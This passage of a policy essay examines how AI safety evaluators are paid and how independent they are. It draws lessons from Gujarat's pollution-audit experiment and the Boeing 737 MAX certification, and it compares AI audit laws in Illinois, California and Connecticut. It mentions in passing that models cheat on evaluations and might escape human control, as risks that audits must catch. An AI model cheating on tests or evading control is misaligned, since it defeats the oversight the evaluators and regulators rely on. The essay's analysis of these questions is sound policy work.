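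AISI's research with Irregular suggests otherwise. It found that evaluators need to let recent models use a lot of computing to understand their hacking ability. Following that advice tends to make models look more dangerous, so a firm trying to please developers would have had little reason to support it. The advice also means more work for testing firms, but it seems to be correct. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, the model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

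People also move between AI developers and government. The US Commerce Department had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the department changed its mind while he was completing the formalities and was expected to appoint Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Hiring from a developer would have given CAISI a director who better understood the companies' models but had more personal ties to the companies.

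Regulators could require advisers to disclose any developer clients and bar them from advising on decisions about those clients. This would be more practical than banning everyone with developer clients, which would leave regulators with very little expertise. A regulator could also publish the technical advice it receives, so that rival experts can criticise testing choices such as the number of attempts. Most importantly, it needs some experts of its own, because otherwise it can't judge a contractor's work and has to take it on trust. AISI has a large technical staff, so it is much better able to judge such work than a regulator that buys most of its testing.

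### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also depend on developers for the AI systems they use, which can cause problems when they disagree about how those systems may be used. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. When the two could not agree, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems.

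Anthropic challenged the label in court. By late April, according to Transformer, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to limit the label temporarily but still planned to decide the case on its merits. Amodei had also met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and President Trump had said a deal for military use was "possible".

While the label was in force, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. The agency may have had an exemption, or different parts of the government may have disagreed. Either way, this makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's software was too dangerous for the military to use.

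Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and even friendly governments had to accept its choice. The American agency that protects civilian networks reportedly had no access. Anthropic had given the model only to American organisations and AISI, so central banks and intelligence agencies abroad worried that they were at a disadvantage.

Anthropic depends on the government too. The label can cost it more than its military sales, because defence contractors may also have to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. A smaller developer might have given in immediately.

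The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, not a company's managers, should decide how the country defends itself, and that an army can't rely on a tool if the supplier may object to how it is used. But Anthropic knows its models' weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a company is normally free to refuse a sale. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from another developer. Punishing Anthropic as a security risk went much further, and may lead other developers to drop their own limits on military use.

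The dispute could also affect safety testing. CAISI is in a different department from the Pentagon, but it needs Anthropic's consent to test unreleased models. Anthropic could withhold that consent in response to pressure from the Pentagon. It could also become more cautious about what it tells CAISI, for fear that another part of the government would use an unfavourable finding against it. The agreements could reduce this fear by limiting the use of test results to safety and security.

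When a military buys an AI model, the best time to settle limits on its use is before the military builds anything around it, while both sides can still walk away easily. After that, the contract could guarantee the military enough time to switch to another supplier. This would protect soldiers who had come to rely on the model and let the developer refuse a new use without endangering them.

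## Evidence from outside AI: pollution auditors in Gujarat and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment on who should pay AI evaluators, but economists ran one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors told the truth much more often when factories no longer chose or paid them. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a regulator letting a manufacturer's employees approve much of the company's work. Two of the planes crashed after software that the regulator had not properly understood pushed their noses down.

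### How Gujarat's factories bought good reports

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering private pollution audits, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor every year, who visited three times to measure its pollution and sent the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board had about 20,000 plants to oversee and could not inspect them all properly.

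The system already had rotation and the threat of losing a licence, two common remedies for auditors who go easy on their clients. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Each of a firm's teams could also take on at most 15 plants a year.

Gujarat's pollution audits did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants could shop around for a cheap and favourable report, so auditors gained customers by being known as lenient. The state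 pollution control board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year trial covering all 473 plants that needed such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random and put them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

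- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

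The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment tested payment by a neutral outsider rather than a levy on the plants, which would be closer to the pooled funds that Anthropic and others have proposed for AI.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare those readings with the auditors' reports.

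| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range when engineers measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, probably because this saved them the cost of measuring and attracted little attention.

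The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen it. More honest firms joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall effect depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the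 reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up.

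### What the experiment could not separate

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But no plants in the second year had the other three parts of the reform without the bonus, so something else might have caused the rise.

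Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If someone checked their work but plants still chose them, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

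Duflo and colleagues also warned that two years might be too short to reveal every problem, since the checkers could eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. But 3ie found that the board had not introduced independent on-site rechecks by 2019. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have influenced it. Gujarat thus adopted the parts that were easy to build into software, but the experiment had not tested those parts without the rechecks.

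The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but continued to let plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025, however, the central government issued national Environment Audit Rules. According to TaxTMI, the rules require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid conflicts of interest. A government-appointed agency certifies the auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

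### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design and then certify that each finished plane matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA lets manufacturers do part of this work on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has a unit for this work. Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, but they legally represent the FAA when they approve a test or sign a certificate. Other Boeing engineers supply the data, the unit decides whether the data meet the FAA's standards, and the FAA supervises the unit.

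*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, defends the arrangement. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, who know the aircraft far better. To check everything itself, the FAA would need a much larger staff and would probably have to hire many of the new engineers from Boeing and its suppliers.

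This is a strong argument for delegating a lot, but a weaker defence of what the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX, because the agency also lost track of a system that could crash the plane.

### How MCAS escaped proper review

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. In some manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In its final form, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly without a command from the pilots.

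The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two other official reviews also found that important FAA staff did not understand the final version of MCAS. One was by the US transportation department's inspector general, and the other by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Taken together, the investigations describe roughly this sequence:

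1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.
2. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.
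3. The FAA left the approval of MCAS largely to Boeing's unit. The international panel later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.
4. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The first version worked only at high speed and moved the tail by about 0.6 degrees. The new one also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not.
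5. In the same year, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training staff agreed, believing that the software worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if MAX pilots needed simulator sessions.
6. In March 2017 the FAA approved the plane as an amended version of the existing 737 design, which meant that it concentrated on what Boeing had changed. This made an accurate description of the changes all the more important.

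A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

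JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main causes identified in the House report. The 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS is a clear example, since the FAA's own representative helped Boeing avoid the FAA's attention. But the conflict of interest does not explain every failure. Some FAA staff knew in 2016 that MCAS had become more powerful, and the agency had no reliable way to get this information to the colleagues who needed it.

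### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened its terms. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the plane's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The agency also approves each member of a manufacturer's unit, assigns them advisers from its own staff, and can fine managers who pressure unit members.

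The law also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit, which left less room for retaliation, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the final check on finished planes. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults (FAA, 2026). View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to return the work to Boeing in 2023, and that the inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections.

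In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in mid-air. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the sloppy factory work that the accident exposed and the cap on production that followed. By then, the FAA's own inspectors had been signing the certificate of every new MAX for four years. An independent check at the end of production can easily miss a fault that workers have already covered with the cabin wall.

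From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for the MAX and the 787. This was a sensible test and much better than three inspections. But Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own, and it knew it was being tested, so it may have behaved unusually well. The FAA's announcement also includes no figures for the faults found.

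The decision covers finished planes and does not let Boeing approve new designs by itself. MCAS was a design problem, so eight good months on the production line are little evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a similar mistake.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. This result matters most for AI because it shows that hiring evaluators with a good reputation is not enough. It is a reason to worry about direct payment, such as Anthropic's to Accenture, even if Accenture's staff are entirely honest in their other work. The effect would probably be a different size in AI, because Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports to small factories and risked little publicity, whereas an AI evaluator that missed an obvious danger could become notorious. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market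 with few auditors, but they point out that it has also failed in concentrated American markets.

Repeat checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a model and let a second team test exactly the same version, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Knowing what to measure is harder. Pollution has units and legal limits, so the engineers in Gujarat could show that an auditor's figure was wrong. But METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating, so a second team using a different method could have reached a different result without either team being careless.

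Paying evaluators for accuracy could suit narrow tests, such as how often a filter blocks a known list of attacks. It would work badly for judgements about whether a model might escape human control, because evaluators would earn most by predicting what the checkers would say, and an unusual opinion may be the most valuable one.

Rechecks would also have to be more frequent. If a regulator rechecks 20% of audits at random, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has about an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck. An AI evaluator that examines only three models a year has a 49% chance, and the regulator would have to recheck about half of its work to raise that to 89%. With so few evaluations, the regulator might as well recheck every one that a major release depends on.

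Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the board punished the worst polluters. In the year before the study, about one in ten of the plants in it had their water or electricity cut off. Most AI evaluators report to nobody with comparable power over a developer. A regulator also needs staff who understand the technology well enough to recognise when to stop it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but it did so only after the second, when it kept the plane on the ground for 20 months.

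The practical defence of delegation also applies to AI. Even the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not repeat all the safety work of every frontier developer, so governments will have to leave much of it to the companies. The MAX case suggests that governments should still review any new function that could cause a disaster, the assumptions about how people will respond when it fails, and any major change after the first review. The dangerous version of MCAS got through because it was introduced after the first review. AI developers also change their models and safeguards shortly before release. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and AISI could not check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. A rule that reopened the evaluation after a substantial change would address both cases, provided that the evaluator, and not only the developer, could decide which changes were substantial.

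Embedded evaluators depend less on the company they assess than the Boeing employees who represented the FAA did. A developer can restrict what METR's staff see and publish, but it doesn't set their salaries or decide whom to lay off.

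## Laws and pledges that require outside audits

METR, Accenture and the British and American government institutes could examine unreleased models only because the developers agreed. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and Connecticut chose instead to approve private verifiers that developers can hire voluntarily. In all three states, the developer will normally choose and pay its own auditor or verifier. A clean audit or a certificate may also help the developer in court, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient one.

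### What governments have adopted

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September. Connecticut first passed its pilot programme in a broad AI bill, SB 5, then replaced it with similar provisions in HB 5222. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these laws with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

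| Measure | Whom it covers, and from when | Who picks and pays | Independence | What becomes public | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on results | A summary and a redacted report | None; other legal duties remain |
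| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer; the state must write the rules by January 2028 | The developer may choose and pay, at market rates | No operational or management dependence; pay can't depend on results | The state's criteria for verifiers | Courts may weigh the fact that an audit took place |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law on AI; they must register from 2029 | The audited company may choose and pay | No relationship likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | The auditor's registration details; the report itself goes to the company | None |
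| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer for a pilot with up to five verifiers | Normally the developer | The state approves the verifiers | An evaluation of the pilot | A certificate helps in court but is not a full shield |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027; no audit | – | – | The developer's own safety documents | – |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it and whose models pose systemic risks | The developer | Evaluators must be qualified and independent | Summaries, where necessary; full reports go to the European AI Office | Helps show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

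New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Neither New York's law nor California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, requires an independent party to check this work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, New York and California laws as versions of one template. A developer will probably write a single framework for all three states, so an audit done for Illinois could expose problems that matter in the other two.

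The European code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it promises to have outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The two main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while the field employs only a few hundred people. Signing helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act, and breaches of the Act can cost up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

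The United States has no federal law requiring outside audits of AI developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. But a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might break consumer protection law. California is already using consumer protection law against OpenAI over the company's claims about safe testing.

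### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

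Each large developer must write and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls.

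The audit therefore checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors will do. But it does not establish that a model is safe, because the developer sets its own thresholds and could pass by promising little and keeping that promise. An ambitious framework is also riskier for the developer, since failing to follow it is a violation, so lawyers may well advise their clients to promise less.

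The auditor's access appears broad as written. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on site. "Materials" clearly includes documents, but it is less certain whether it includes the model itself or conversations with staff.

The act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to auditors. This gap is unfortunate, given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, apparently in part over contact with an outside evaluator. Legislators could close it by adding the word "auditors" to the list.

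The independence rule bars an auditor from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other. Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, which has invested in it, and Scale AI could not audit Meta, which has a stake in it. The rule might also bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because Accenture earns money from Claude, but "financial interest" often means ownership and the act does not define the term. The rule does not cover stakes held by a developer's rivals, so Scale could still audit OpenAI, although OpenAI probably wouldn't choose it.

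A developer can replace its auditor every year and might do so after a critical report. Illinois forbids making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract can still have a reason to be lenient, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer can make the same redactions even if the attorney general asks for the report. A lawsuit might force the developer to disclose the rest, but the attorney general would first need a reason to sue.

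The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers, and trivial for the largest developers. A published finding could cost a company much more by driving away customers or helping people who sue. Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but the public may never learn the results if the company runs the audit through its lawyers.

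### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

The alternative in California and Connecticut grew out of an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises this family of proposals, in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. In Hadfield's version, developers must buy oversight from one of these private regulators, which the government holds to account.

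If a state required a model's safeguards to stop 99% of attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon, one verifier might hire biologists to attack the model by hand, while another might build an automated attacker. Developers would prefer whichever was cheaper, and verifiers would compete to find better methods. The legislature wouldn't have to specify testing methods that would be out of date within a year.

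This approach is attractive because the verifiers would know more about the technology than most officials and could change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has proposed a version called private governance, compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned his version into model legislation.

Competition among verifiers improves quality only if somebody can judge that quality. When an outcome can be measured, a state can repeat the test and catch a verifier that exaggerates. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model might escape human control, so a verifier could compete by running fewer and easier tests for that risk, and its certificate would look much like any other.

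The verifiers in these laws are called independent verification organisations. California's bill, SB 813, changed a great deal in the legislature. According to AI Frontiers, an earlier version would have shielded developers from tort liability, meaning claims for the harm they cause, if they met the standards of an accredited private body. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later version with a new state commission and two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for companies that went substantially further. The final law has no shield, commission or tiers. AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed, but it passed without the shield.

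The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an existing state agency to publish criteria for verifiers by January 2028 and develop procedures for suspending them. The agency will consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Each verifier must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", though Illinois had required audits two months earlier.

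California's companion law regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls meet state law. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars auditors with any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Accenture would have more trouble with this rule than with the one in Illinois. Auditors also can't evaluate systems they helped design, the problem Arthur Andersen had at Enron. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

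The legislature weakened one safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterward may still audit it leniently. People who worked on the subject of the audit at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

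Connecticut's pilot is smaller. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the original version as a test of whether outside verification can ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The replacement is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), whose full title also mentions artificial intelligence. It allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers and requires a research institute to evaluate the programme and recommend next steps. Fathom, which supports the law, describes it as a voluntary framework in which experts assess AI products against state standards.

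A pilot with an evaluation is a good way to try an untested idea. The evaluators would learn most if they had a second verifier check some certified products without telling the first, as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

### When a certificate protects the developer in court

Hadfield's proposal makes oversight compulsory, so developers need no reward for taking part. A voluntary scheme has to offer one, such as legal protection, which costs the state nothing up front. But legal protection can harm the public because it gives developers less reason to test internally.

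Take again the invented developer whose model has a dangerous flaw with probability 10%. Internal testing costs $2 million and reduces that to 4%. If it releases a flawed model, suppose it loses $30 million in lawsuits and $10 million in business. Two certifiers charge the same fee, but the strict one insists on internal testing and the lenient one does not. The developer's total expected cost, leaving out the fee, depends on what the certificate does in court:

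| Effect of a certificate | Cost with the strict certifier | Cost with the lenient certifier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one blocks all lawsuits | $2.4m | $1.0m | Lenient |
| Either one halves the expected damages | $3.0m | $2.5m | Lenient |
| The strict one halves the damages, the lenient one cuts them by 10% | $3.0m | $3.7m | Strict |

Without any certificate, the developer would test, at a total cost of $3.6 million. With a full shield, it stops testing and chooses the lenient certifier, which raises the chance of releasing a flawed model from 4% to 10% and leaves the public less safe than with no scheme.

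The second row shows that replacing the shield with evidence is not enough if courts treat all certificates alike. In this example, the strict certifier is cheaper only if a lenient certificate cuts the damages by less than a third. A judge or jury would have to tell the two certificates apart, probably with help from experts on both sides. That will be difficult at first, but easier if the audit report has to state what the auditor tested and what it couldn't see, as AB 1405 requires.

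California's final wording is close to the safer end. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause applies whether or not the developer passed the audit. A developer could therefore tell the jury that it had hired an auditor, and the victim's lawyer could reply that the developer had ignored the auditor's findings. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's certificates also help companies in court without shielding them completely.

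Illinois offers developers no special protection, but they could still present a clean audit as evidence that they took reasonable care. In practice, this may differ little from California's approach, since a court would probably consider the audit relevant anyway. The more important difference is between these laws and a full shield, under which a victim would lose even after proving that the developer was careless.

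A developer that fears lawsuits may avoid outside audits because plaintiffs could use a critical report against it. Barring that use could encourage more honest audits, but a legislature could make the protection much narrower. For example, it could bar only findings about problems that the developer disclosed and fixed before anyone was hurt. Victims could still sue over everything else.

### Would the threat of losing a licence keep certifiers honest?

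Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that a lenient verifier risks its whole business, because the state can withdraw its licence. When the agency decides whether to suspend or remove a verifier, SB 813 directs it to consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and failure to follow proper standards.

The threat of losing a licence can be powerful. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $10 million a year and expects to keep its licence for five more years, so it has $50 million to lose. If passing a weak developer would bring in $2 million, doing so is worth the risk only if the chance of losing the licence is below 4%. If a state closely rechecked one certificate in ten and recognised leniency half of the time, that chance would be 5%.

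There are only a few frontier developers, so one of them might provide all of the certifier's profit for a year, or $10 million in this example. The chance of losing the licence would then have to rise above 20%, and the state would have to recheck two certificates in five. The state would also need staff who could recognise a weak evaluation, but governments' shortage of such people was one reason for using private verifiers.

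A state might also hesitate to remove verifiers that companies depend on. If Connecticut approved five verifiers and removed two, the remaining three might not be able to take on the extra work, and companies that had relied on the other two would complain. Smaller penalties would help, such as a fine, a temporary ban on new clients or a compulsory second audit at the verifier's expense, because a regulator is more likely to impose them.

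Regulators can't wait for accidents to expose lax certifiers, because the accidents that matter most are rare. A certifier could approve careless developers for years before one of them caused a disaster, and withdrawing the certifier's licence afterwards would not help the victims.

### Four levels of assurance

The laws distinguish only between developers that have an audit and those that don't. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

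Suppose a developer claims that it blocks requests for help with biological weapons wherever its model runs. These invented conclusions show roughly what an auditor could say at each level:

| Level | Position in January 2026 | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI | The version tested blocked 97% of dangerous requests, assuming that the public gets the same version. |
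| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | Internal records and interviews also show that the company filters the models its own staff use, and that managers followed the release policy. |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Direct checks of the company's systems found no unfiltered copy, so the conclusion depends very little on the company's own records. |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company could not have hidden an important unfiltered copy, even if it had tried to deceive the auditor. |

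The labels could reduce the false reassurance that worries critics of voluntary evaluation. If METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had carried an AAL-1 label, readers would have known immediately that it was far from a guarantee. An Illinois audit should resemble AAL-2 in examining the whole company, but it will test compliance with one act rather than the developer's safety claims in general.

The levels would also show which promises nobody can verify yet. For example, the joint slowdown that Amodei proposed seems to require AAL-4, because an auditor would have to rule out secret training. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make the two highest levels possible.

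The proposed safeguards for independence go further than the state laws. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If no single organisation had all the skills needed, several could form a consortium. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

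Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An annual audit can't do this by itself, so they propose extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, plus automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

They recommend a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would be more demanding than California's registry, which mostly relies on people to report misconduct. They also want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice.

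These requirements would cost more than the current system, and strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people. It would be reasonable to start with disclosure and waiting periods, which are cheap, and raise the other requirements as the field grows.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

AI Frontiers opposes letting developers hire their own certifiers and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer has a financial reason to judge the risk accurately because it has to pay the claim if it misses a danger, while an auditor that makes the same mistake may lose some of its reputation.

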